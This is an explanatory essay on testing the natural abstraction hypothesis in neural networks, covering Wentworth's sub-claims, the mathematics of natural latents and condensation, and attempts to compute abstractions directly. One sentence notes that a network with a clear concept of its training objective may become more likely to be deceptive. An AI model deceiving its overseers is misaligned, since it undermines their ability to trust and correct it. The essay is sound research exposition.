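# Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis in Neural Networks

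## The hypothesis and the three kinds of experiment it calls for

The natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) is the claim that the world has compact summaries which many kinds of learning system, humans included, come to use. Candidates include "tree", "gear" and "temperature", each of which stands for an enormous number of atoms and leaves out nearly everything about them. The standard statement comes from John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which outlines a research project. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. Most of the evidence since then comes from artificial neural networks, because a researcher can train many of them on chosen data and read every number inside.

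### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. In symbols, a layer turns a list *x* into *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and *f* is often a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs are the layer's activations, and each position in the output list is a unit, or neuron. Given a photograph of a dog, a layer of 512 units produces a list of 512 activations, which is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer.

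A training run begins with random weights, determined by a seed. A program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs fall short of an objective, such as predicting the right label for an image or the next word of a text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Two runs that differ only in seed use the same data, objective and architecture (the layout of the layers), but finish with different weights.

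Part of that difference is only in how the units are numbered. Swapping units 3 and 40 in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. So there is no reason to expect unit 3 of one network to correspond to unit 3 of another, and showing that two networks learned "the same thing" requires a comparison that ignores the numbering.

### Wentworth's statement

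Wentworth's version of the hypothesis makes a physical claim and a cognitive claim. For most systems, the information that matters "far away" has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, and these low-dimensional summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use. A wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same summaries.

The usual illustration is a gas in a sealed box. Each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so even a tiny initial error grows exponentially and soon makes a detailed forecast useless. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, and after a short time an observer can do no better than predict from those three quantities. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, each with three position and three velocity coordinates, so three numbers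 replace more than 10²⁴. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth adds that the same is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, since the loss of detail is a property of the gas.

A few numbers can also summarise a household object, though less neatly. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. Six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. "Far away" can also mean later in time. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), an early overview of the idea, repeats Wentworth's example of the video game StarCraft, where a player's resources summarise most of what matters in the long run.

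The gas argument covers only part of the hypothesis. It shows which quantities a good predictor of the gas could use, but not whether a network with limited data and a particular training method will find them, or whether "tree" or "friend" resembles energy closely enough for the same reasoning to apply.

### Three sub-claims and their experiments

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims and attached an experiment to each.

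Abstractability is the claim that the compact summaries exist. To test it, a researcher simulates a realistic system in low-level detail, picks out a chunk, and works out how much of the information in that chunk is relevant to distant parts of the simulation. The result would support the claim if a handful of numbers could hold the relevant information, and would count against it, at least for that system, if the number needed grew in proportion to the size of the chunk.

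Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Testing it takes the same kind of simulation, but the researcher looks at the content of the summary. In a simulated gearbox, the information that carries over a distance should be each gear's rotation angle. A person has to decide whether the output is recognisable, so this test is more open to generous interpretation than counting dimensions.

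Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems arrive at roughly the same summaries. To test it, a researcher trains a predictor or an agent on a simulated world whose abstractions are known in advance, then looks for those abstractions inside the trained system. Wentworth regarded convergence as the more mathematical of the sub-claims. Ideally, theorems would establish which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, and experiments would help researchers work out what those theorems should be.

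None of these experiments was ready to run in 2021. The simulations for abstractability and human-compatibility require a way to compute information at a distance, and the obvious method integrates over all the noisy variables in between, which is infeasible for a system of realistic size. The convergence experiment requires a reliable test of whether a network has learned a given abstraction. The outline also lacked criteria for success and failure, which one reader asked for in a later review on the forum where it appeared.

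The project was supposed to produce an instrument that, placed in an environment, would provably learn every learnable abstraction there and present them all in a standard, legible form, "like a thermometer for abstractions" in Wentworth's phrase. The final test of the hypothesis would be to use it on the real world and see whether recognisable human concepts came out. But an ordinary thermometer is useful because a single number per object predicts which of two touching objects will warm up, whatever they are made of. An abstraction thermometer would need a comparable regularity across learning systems, and that regularity is more or less the convergence claim. Evidence for convergence therefore has to come partly from cruder tools.

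Wentworth's 2025 update divides the work differently, into "territory-first" and "mind-first" approaches. In the first, researchers study physical systems and look for properties that make particular summaries well suited to them, as with the gas. In the second, they train networks on images or video of the real world, examine how the networks represent it, and repeat this with other architectures and datasets to see what recurs. He considers the mind-first approach much less developed, but many machine-learning researchers do something close to it for their own reasons. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between 1 and 10 full-time researchers work on the agenda itself. Yet its list of relevant outputs includes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a separate group's claim that representations in increasingly capable models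 converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

### What "the same abstractions" commits one to

Three sub-claims turn out to be too coarse for judging experiments. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review and critique of Wentworth's programme, break the part about learning systems into four:

- Claim 1a: most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One system might track a gear's angle and speed, another its mass and temperature. None tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it.
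- Claim 1b: the set they draw on is roughly discrete. A system could in principle track a blend such as *a* × speed + *b* × temperature, and by varying *a* and *b* one gets a continuous family of possible abstractions. The claim is that real systems settle on speed and on temperature, with only slight ambiguity around each.
- Claim 1c: general-purpose systems can learn all of them. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from very few examples on meeting some. A larger system may still track more detail than a human brain can handle.
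- Claim 1d: humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems in question.

Claim 1b gets the least attention of the four, but it is important. In a discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a critique of the hypothesis, Wentworth accepted that weak or narrow systems will often use different subsets of the natural abstractions. He argued that the non-trivial prediction in such cases comes from discreteness, which implies that we should not find systems spread along a continuum.

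The 2021 overview credits John Maxwell with a related distinction between a "unique" and a "useful" version of the hypothesis. In the unique version, humans and AI systems converge on one definitive abstraction. In the useful version, good abstractions are few enough that a capable AI system that looks widely will probably find ones that correspond to ours. Two networks that divide up the same data differently are a much bigger problem for the unique version than for the useful one. Wentworth's wording has also varied. The 2021 outline identifies the summaries with "exactly" the high-level concepts that humans typically use, whereas Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, refer to "most human concepts". A single human concept that fails to fit would contradict only the first formulation.

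Chan, Lang and Jenner also separate the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a claim about how to describe those abstractions mathematically. They call the first the universality hypothesis, and it includes claims 1a to 1d. The second, their redundant information hypothesis, is that the right mathematical description of those abstractions is information that a system encodes many times over. The speed of a gear is redundant in this sense because one can estimate it from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch of the metal, whereas one can't estimate the velocity of a single atom from distant patches.

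Either claim could be true without the other. Networks might agree closely on concepts that the redundancy mathematics fails to identify, or the mathematics might identify well-defined quantities that no network learns. Redundancy alone also doesn't make concepts discrete. If speed and temperature can both be estimated from many patches of the gear, so can any combination of them. Comparisons between trained networks therefore mainly test universality, and the mathematics, including Wentworth's later work on natural latents, needs separate tests.

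Alignment researchers care about the answer because people's values concern trees, music and other people, and hardly ever the positions of particles. If an AI system's internal concepts are close to human ones, researchers can hope to understand its reasoning in familiar terms, and perhaps to find the concept they want inside it and direct the system towards that. If the concepts are alien, both plans are unlikely to work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess is that his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, comes from this question. He takes Yudkowsky to expect concepts fundamentally foreign to ours "at least in the places which matter". Shared concepts would not be enough to make a system safe. The 2021 overview points out that a network with a clear concept of its training objective may also be more likely to become deceptive.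 It also reports that Wentworth gave the simplest scheme for exploiting shared concepts only a 10 to 20% chance of working, even if a network had already learned a simple representation of human values.

### What two networks can share

"These two networks learned the same abstraction" can mean at least four things, and they form a ladder from weak to strong.

| What the networks share | What this amounts to | What can still differ |
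|---|---|---|
| Information | Some procedure recovers the same facts about the input from either representation | How difficult the recovery is |
| Geometry | The same inputs lie close together, and the same inputs far apart, in both | Which units carry which property |
| Individual features | A unit or direction in one responds to the same recognisable property as a unit or direction in the other | How each network computes the feature, and what it does with it |
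| A working mechanism | Both reach their output through the same internal steps | The exact weights |

Matching behaviour does not show that two systems share abstractions, even in the weakest sense. As Wentworth remarked on AXRP, a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave optimally even though everything in between looked like noise.

Shared information is a weak result for a similar reason. A one-way permutation, a cryptographic scramble that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo, would preserve all the information in a network's representation, yet no other system could use the output. Chan, Lang and Jenner identify this as a gap in the existing mathematics, which deals with quantities of information, whereas the practical hope is that translating between human and machine concepts will be fairly easy. Wentworth's 2025 update still lists which representations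 are natural as an open problem.

Comparing geometry avoids the scrambling problem, but it cannot show whether two networks have the same individual features. Suppose one network has a unit for a gear's speed and another for its temperature, on comparable scales. A second network has one unit for the sum of the two and one for their difference, each divided by √2. The distance between any two inputs is identical in both networks, so a comparison of distances gives a perfect score even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other. Claim 1b is about whether networks tend to represent speed and temperature rather than blends of them, so testing it requires comparing individual features.

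Two networks can share a feature but compute it differently. For example, two image classifiers might both have a unit that responds to dogs' heads, but one might rely on the shape of the snout and the other on the texture of the fur. Interpretability researchers do sometimes report that the mechanisms match too. According to a comment under the 2021 overview, different vision networks share both features and the circuits that compute them, which are small groups of connected units. Real comparisons mostly show partial agreement, so two networks can share many features and still differ in overall geometry.

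Every rung also raises the question of whether the shared thing matches a human concept, a real structure in the environment, or neither. The overview describes an example from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which used images processed so that the only useful features left were fragile patterns that people do not find meaningful. Classifiers trained on these images performed well on a test set, and the dataset worked for other architectures too. The patterns were real regularities in the data that different networks could exploit, so the result fits convergence rather well but fits human-compatibility badly.

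## What the mathematics of natural latents predicts

Networks can agree on regularities that mean nothing to people, so it would help to know in advance which regularities different learners should share. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical answer in terms of latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain what we observe, such as the unknown bias of a die behind a series of rolls. Two models can make identical predictions while using quite different latent variables, a difficulty that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Their theory identifies a class of latent variables that leaves models much less room to differ in this way.

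### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a system has parts X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, such as patches of an image or chunks of a gas, and let Λ be a candidate latent variable.

Λ satisfies mediation if the parts are independent given its value, so that P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | Λ). Someone who already knows a die's bias learns nothing about the next roll from the earlier ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls. With two parts, the mediation error is the number of bits they still share given Λ.

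Λ satisfies redundancy if each part alone determines its value. The exact condition is H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every part i, where H(Λ|Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xᵢ. (A fair coin carries 1 bit of uncertainty before it lands.) The approximate condition is H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, where ε is small. In a photograph of a bicycle, the frame's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of it.

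A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. Any reasonably large part of the gas gives nearly the same temperature reading, and once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one part gives you almost no further information about a distant part.

A variable can satisfy the mediation condition but fail the redundancy condition. For example, let X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B), where S, A and B are independent fair coin tosses. S mediates because A and B are independent, and it is redundant because either part reveals it exactly, so S is a natural latent. The pair (S, A) also mediates, because nothing in X₁ can vary once (S, A) is known. But X₂ contains no information about A, so H((S, A)|X₂) = 1 bit and redundancy fails.

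Noise can rule out an exact natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ each be a copy of S, flipped independently with probability 0.1. S still mediates exactly because the two flips are independent, but one noisy copy doesn't determine S. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. No other variable is an exact natural latent either, because we would have to be able to compute it from either copy and get the same answer every time. Since the copies sometimes disagree, only a constant meets that requirement, and a constant can't account for the correlation between them.

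If each part holds five noisy copies of S instead of one, the uncertainty about S after seeing one part falls to about 0.04 bits. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend using larger parts for a die, because one roll gives little information about its bias, while two batches of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate.

| System | Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Largest redundancy error (bits) |
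|---|---|---|---|
| One shared bit, one private bit each | S | 0 | 0 |
| Same | (S, A) | 0 | 1 |
| Same | A constant | 1 | 0 |
| One noisy copy per part | S | 0 | 0.47 |
| Same | A constant | 0.32 | 0 |
| Five noisy copies per part | S | 0 | 0.04 |

### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the parts, and a latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then the value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

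The proof is short when there are only two parts, X₁ and X₂. Redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) and Λ′ = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so for each value of Λ there is only one possible value of Λ′.

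The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. With two parts, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which face came up more often), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always match unless the bias is close to one half, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

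The theorem applies to translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide the system into those parts. Each agent uses a latent variable that mediates between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

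The "if" half follows directly, since a natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because any part trivially mediates between itself and the rest. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. In the toy system, if Alice uses S, Bob can recover it from whatever mediator he uses. If she uses (S, A) and Bob uses S, he cannot recover A.

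The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's. Each latent determines the other only when both agents use natural latents. The guarantee is also weak when the errors are large. With one noisy copy per part, the bound allows 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a variable whose total uncertainty is only 1 bit.

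### Information at a distance

Wentworth had earlier approached abstraction through long chains of cause and effect. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), he compares the physical world to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. A toaster's temperature, for instance, affects a thermometer across the room only through many layers of air. If the layers are M₁, M₂, M₃, ..., each depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The information that Mₙ carries about M₁ cannot increase as n grows, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, after which each layer passes on nearly all the remaining information about M₁.

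Formally, this remaining information is the conditional distribution P(M₁|Mₙ), which is what someone who sees only layer n should believe about the original message. These distributions converge as n grows. Wentworth interprets this to mean that information travels far only when it is carried by deterministic constraints, which are quantities that stay equal from one layer to the next. For example, if the layers are successive moments in time, the total energy of an isolated gas is such a quantity.

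The constraints may hold only in the limit. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in every cut. The average length changes less with each generation because the errors increasingly cancel out, and the standard deviation of its total error approaches σ. So the average keeps a noisy record of the original length indefinitely, even though it is never exactly equal from one generation to the next.

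The theorem puts no limit on how large the surviving summary can be. Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote out a full proof, make this objection in *Natural Abstractions*. If every player passes on a million-bit file perfectly, the theorem holds and the "summary" is the whole file. Wentworth had called the claim about low-dimensional summaries "basically proven", while noting that he had not yet dealt with dimension. In reply to the critique, he conceded that "basically proven" was too strong. He had assumed from experience with physics that there would be few deterministic constraints, and he accepted that this might well be false in general. The small summary of a gas therefore depends on the properties of gases, and researchers have to establish separately whether any other system has one.

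The result is also restricted to infinite distance, while most useful concepts apply at finite range. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's speed is useful to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy. *A rough and incomplete review*, a 2023 critique of Wentworth's research, argues that the limiting statement does not arise from any sensible statement about finite cases.

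Another of Wentworth's definitions doesn't use the chain. It starts with a sample of all the parts, then redraws one part at a time, at random given the values of the others. Information about the original sample is redundant if it survives many of these redraws. In the toy system with private bits, the original values of A and B are lost as soon as their parts are redrawn, but S is never lost because the other part always determines its value.

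With single noisy copies, no information survives repeated redrawing. The copies have a correlation of 0.64, and if we redraw them in turn, each step multiplies the correlation with the starting values by another 0.64, leaving about 0.01 after ten steps. Yet the copies share 0.32 bits, which a network could use to predict one from the other. A definition based on the long run can therefore discard information that is useful for prediction. It can also keep too much, since anything that appears in just two parts may survive. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore suggest redrawing several parts at a time, so that only widely repeated information survives.

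### When equal predictions force equal representations

Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, addresses the same question starting from the model. It concerns when two models that make the same predictions must also have the same internals, up to some simple transformation. The question has a simple answer for the last layer of many neural networks.

Many classifiers and language models assign probabilities in the form P(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here f(x) is the network's final representation of the input x, a list of d numbers, and g(y) is a list of d numbers attached to the possible output y. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose a second network, with lists f* and g*, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Comparing each output y with a fixed reference output y₀ gives

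f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f*(x)·[g*(y) − g*(y₀)].

If the outputs are varied enough, we can choose d of them for which the differences in brackets are linearly independent. That gives d linear equations for the d entries of f(x), whose solution is f(x) = A f*(x), with the same matrix A for every input. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a general version in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021).

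This is a strong result about information, since a linear map is easy to find and apply. It constrains geometry and individual features less, because A can stretch distances and mix units, and it does not constrain the earlier layers.

Exact agreement is essential. Take three outputs with lists (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.001), and let the final representation be (u, v), with v between −1 and 1. Two networks could agree on u for every input and have completely unrelated values of v. Their log-odds between the first and third outputs would differ by at most 0.002, which would be very hard to detect in practice, yet no linear map would turn one representation into the other. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a small gap between two models' predictions, by the usual measure (the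 Kullback–Leibler divergence), does not guarantee similar representations. Real networks never match exactly, so theorems about equal predictions can't by themselves explain why their representations should agree.

### Condensation, an alternative account

A natural latent is a single variable shared by every part of a system, but most systems have structure at several levels. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) allows many latent variables, each attached to the parts it describes.

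*Condensation* (Demski, 2025), an introduction to Eisenstat's theory, explains the idea with an information desk. The staff keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them, and the goal is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. Ordinary data compression would put everything in one dense volume, which the clerk would have to fetch every time. Fetching little text for every possible set of questions requires separate notebooks, with shared material written once and tagged correctly.

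*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen at random from two options, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Storing the three words separately takes 2 bits each, so answering a question about the first two requires reading 4 bits. Those two words contain only 3 bits of information between them, and the extra bit comes from counting the topic twice. If we store the topic once, tagged with all three words, and add 1 bit per word for the remaining choice, then answering a question about any set of the words requires reading exactly as many bits as those words contain. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. If we tag the topic with only the second and third words, some questions count it twice again.

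Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree in the following sense. For any group of variables, the latents attached to that group and to all larger groups containing it form a bundle, and the bundle in one condensation determines the matching bundle in the other. The result also has approximate versions.

*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement result for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. A variation on Kirchner's example illustrates the extra generality. Suppose the first two words also share a bit that the third lacks, such as whether both are in capitals. Then no natural latent exists over all three words, because the topic alone does not mediate between them and the extra bit is not redundant across all three. Condensation handles this by attaching the topic to all three words and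 the capitalization bit to the first two.

Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. For example, two bits can be independent fair coin tosses while a third records whether they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no pair has shared content to store in a latent. Storing all three separately therefore takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information.

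Two models can also agree without their latents matching one-to-one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down by one step at random. One model might use the walk's position at certain moments as its latents, and another the position at different moments. There is no reason to prefer either set, but each latent in one model can be inferred with fair confidence from a few latents in the other. Eisenstat gets cleaner one-to-one matches only by requiring latents to be about clearly different groups of variables. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a follow-up, reports that a low retrieval cost implies the main conditions he uses for approximate agreement.

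### Predictions for trained networks

These theorems are not specifically about neural networks, but in some cases they apply directly. Suppose a network takes X₁ as input and predicts X₂ using only the activations Z of a middle layer. If its predictions are as good as any that could be made from X₁, then Z contains all the information in X₁ about X₂. Z therefore mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must determine any natural latent.

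An imperfect network's mediation error is at most its excess loss, the number of bits by which its average prediction error exceeds the best possible. In the system with one shared bit and two private bits, if a network's loss is within 0.05 bits of the best possible, its activations leave at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about S. This bound avoids the problem with nearly equal predictions because it concerns only information that matters for prediction. Any other information in the layer can still differ freely between networks.

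Finding S in such a network would therefore confirm little more than that training had succeeded. Experiments can be more informative if they test what the theorems leave undecided.

- **Private details:** a network with plenty of capacity may keep A as well as S. Wentworth and Lorell argue that systems with limited bandwidth should tend towards the natural latent, since it is the smallest mediator. If so, narrowing the middle layer should bring a probe's accuracy on A down towards 50% while its accuracy on S stays near 100%.
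- **Degree of redundancy:** networks trained from different seeds should agree more closely on quantities that each part reveals clearly. A researcher can vary this by changing the noise or the number of copies. If networks agreed just as well on private details, their agreement would need some other explanation, such as a shared architecture.
- **Direction of translation:** if a human concept is a natural latent, it should be recoverable from a good predictor's activations. Recovering the activations from the human concept may be impossible.
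- **Groups of features:** if condensation is the better description, a feature in one network may correspond to a small group in another, so a search for single matching features would understate the agreement.

Kirchner proposes a test of the last kind, extracting features from a language model twice, with a different seed for the extraction method each time, and checking whether the resulting concepts agree as Eisenstat's theorem implies. His experiments with the retrieval cost did not test that theorem.

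### What the theory leaves open

Natural latents do not solve the problem of encoding, since Λ can be a function of Bob's latent and still be hard to compute from it. They also allow a gear's speed and temperature to be mixed together. Condensation allows this too, because it merges latents with the same scope, and both quantities concern the same patches of metal. The existing mathematics therefore predicts shared information, but not the separate features that claim 1b requires.

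How to divide the world into variables is also unsettled. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. Physicists use both the particles' two positions and their centre of mass and displacement from each other to describe such a system. The two positions contain redundant information, because either one reveals the side, but the centre of mass and displacement don't, because only the centre of mass reveals it.

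Wentworth replied that the physical world strongly favours a division into local patches, since an agent's senses do not normally mix the states of distant places. This is plausible for a camera image, but the critics doubted that it covers every reasonable choice, and the centre of mass is an ordinary quantity that combines distant particles. The size of the pieces also matters, because one cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, but usually can from a large enough piece of the animal. For text, Kirchner divided passages by word position and noted that using phrases instead would give a different account of the concepts. Anyone who tries to compute natural latents from data must first choose how to divide it.

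Trained networks may also not fit the assumptions well. Training a network to predict the missing half of an image encourages it to learn a latent that mediates between the halves, but a classifier that only has to output "dog" may discard the colour of the coat, even though every patch of fur reveals it. Two networks trained on different data may not even make the same predictions. Demski adds that condensation ignores limits on computation, which heavily restrict what a real network can learn. When Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review, no theorem showed that training selects natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2025 that limited bandwidth favours them, but this argument is still an intuition, so experiments have to test whether real training produces them.

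## Attempts to compute natural abstractions directly

The most direct test of the theory would be to compute a system's natural abstractions from the definitions and examine the result. Wentworth has tried this several times since 2021, more recently with Lorell.

The main obstacle is still the amount of computation needed to integrate over everything that lies between distant chunks, and the answer itself can be too large to write down. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of a wooden chair made of many small patches. A table with one entry for every combination of patch states grows exponentially with the number of patches, so 50 patches with 10 states each would need 10⁵⁰ entries.

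### A linear world

In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth avoided this problem by choosing a system that can be solved exactly using only matrix arithmetic. He scattered 50,000 points on a plane, joined neighbouring points into triangles, and gave each point a variable equal to a weighted sum of the variables feeding into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. The system resembles a solid object whose small pieces push and pull on each other and move randomly with heat.

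He then picked two distant neighbourhoods, with 109 and 129 variables. Call these lists of variables X and Y, each with mean zero. In a Gaussian system, everything X reveals about Y is contained in the best linear prediction,

E[Y|X] = Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ X,

where Σ_XX holds the covariances among the variables in X and Σ_YX those between Y and X. The number of separate quantities needed to summarise X is therefore the rank of Σ_YX, which equals the number of its non-zero singular values. It could have been as high as 109.

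The three largest singular values were about 599,000, 122 and 0.19, and the fourth was 0.001. Wentworth attributed the smallest singular values to rounding error and concluded that at most seven numbers, and probably three, summarised everything relevant. He repeated the calculation with a third neighbourhood in place of the second and again found that about three numbers were enough. The first two summary variables had correlations of around 0.996 with the earlier ones, so much the same summary was relevant to both neighbourhoods, as the hypothesis predicts.

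When Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of variables on its edge grew while the size of the summary stayed flat. This ruled out the trivial explanation that the summary was just the edge variables, which always form a valid summary because they screen off the interior from everything outside. The layout of the connections mattered more than the neighbourhood's size. On random graphs where any two points are only a few steps apart, the summaries needed 10 or 12 variables, and the match between vantage points was inconsistent. Wentworth considers such graphs a poor model of physical space.

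The count of three depends on how small a value must be to be treated as zero. Covariance also depends on the variables' units, and two quantities that barely vary can have a tiny covariance and still predict each other well. The calculation therefore found a few large shared fluctuations, but didn't show that only three numbers' worth of information is shared. The variables have no everyday meaning, so the result supports abstractability in one kind of system and has no bearing on human concepts. One commenter said that living and engineered systems keep some quantities under control by adjusting many parts together, coordination that would be rare in a random graph.

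### Chaos and the Game of Life

Wentworth hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region of their behaviour as approximately linear. This failed because chaos is not a local property. A chaotic system eventually returns very close to an earlier state, often after a long excursion. A linear approximation can show how quickly nearby trajectories separate within a small region, but which information survives depends on the whole excursion. Wentworth gave up on the linear approach within six months and returned to theory, which led to the telephone theorem. The theorem was appealing partly because finding conserved quantities means solving equations, which is usually much easier than computing the integrals.

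A later attempt used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. These rules produce recognisable objects such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. A method would clearly have succeeded if it identified gliders without any hint that they existed. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth reports that he and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate natural abstractions in this system and that it "basically did not work". A commenter asked which abstractions they had been looking for and how the calculation failed. Without those details, we can't tell whether the algorithm was poor or the system lacks compact summaries.

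### Small image networks

The 2022 update also mentions that Wentworth had calculated "local" natural abstractions in an image-generating network, and that this "worked quite well". He didn't write up the experiment, but comments under *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022) describe one that closely fits this description.

Wentworth calls the hoped-for abstraction thermometer a "pragmascope." This program would take a trained network, and perhaps its environment, and return the summaries the network had learned. He proposed several checks for it. Different architectures trained on the same data should yield subsets of the same summaries, and two networks with the same summaries should be able to predict the same things on new data. A network should also answer questions involving a human concept accurately only if the program lists that concept among the network's summaries.

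As a first step, he suggested comparing everything two networks had learned at once, without separating it into concepts. The networks would have different architectures but train on the same data *x*, until both had zero error. A small change d*x* in the data shifts a network's best weights by dθ, where

H dθ = −M dx.

Here H describes how sharply the loss (the training error) curves as the weights change, and M describes how the slope of the loss responds to the data. The researcher would find the data changes that move the first network's weights in the directions where its loss curves most sharply. Wentworth predicted that the same changes would move the second network's weights in the directions where the second network's loss curves most sharply.

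He tried the idea on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated all the effects, and the pattern he was looking for did not matter much. One commenter gave a reason to expect the prediction to fail. If every image has a white background, a network can use any combination of background pixels as a constant, and nothing would make two networks use the same combination. Another thought that even a positive result would mean little, because two networks with zero error already behave almost identically on the data, which could by itself make their loss curvature similar.

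Wentworth then turned to a simple generative network, which converts a list of input numbers *z* into an image G(*z*). He computed its Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when each input number changes slightly. Its singular values distinguish the ways the image can easily change from the ways it can't.

He reported that when two separately trained generators were given inputs that made them produce approximately the same image, they roughly agreed on how that image could vary. He also divided the image into chunks to check a rough local version of the hypothesis, which predicts that distant chunks should depend strongly on the same few input directions and otherwise on different ones. He reported that this prediction was "basically correct".

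Wentworth called this work "rough heuristic testing" and gave no numbers. The agreement between generators mainly concerns their outputs. Both had learned to draw the same kinds of image, so we would expect similar small variations regardless of how they worked inside. Wentworth accepted that the experiment provided little evidence about network internals. The finding about chunks is closer to the theory. But a generator usually has far fewer inputs than pixels, which forces distant chunks to share some input directions even before training. It would therefore have been useful to run the same check on an untrained generator.

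### The image editor and fluid mechanics

The conditions for natural latents still work when they hold only approximately, and in late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell tried to turn the theory into a product. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes the three to four months they spent on an image editor, which was meant to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let a user edit them. If natural latents match human concepts, an edit should feel like changing something in the scene, such as moving one person's head. They tried the easiest and hackiest option at each step, hoping that it would either work or at least fail informatively.

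The editor did not work very well, and they got very little useful feedback from the attempt. Wentworth says they both now consider the project "a pretty major mistake".

A reader asked how this failure fitted with the earlier success. Wentworth replied that the earlier experiment had used "a little MNIST net" and had worked about as well. The first time, he had only wanted to "move any stuff in any natural way at all". He therefore judged similar performance a success in one project and a failure in the other, which makes it hard to treat either verdict as evidence about the hypothesis. The failure is also hard to interpret because any of the shortcuts could have caused it.

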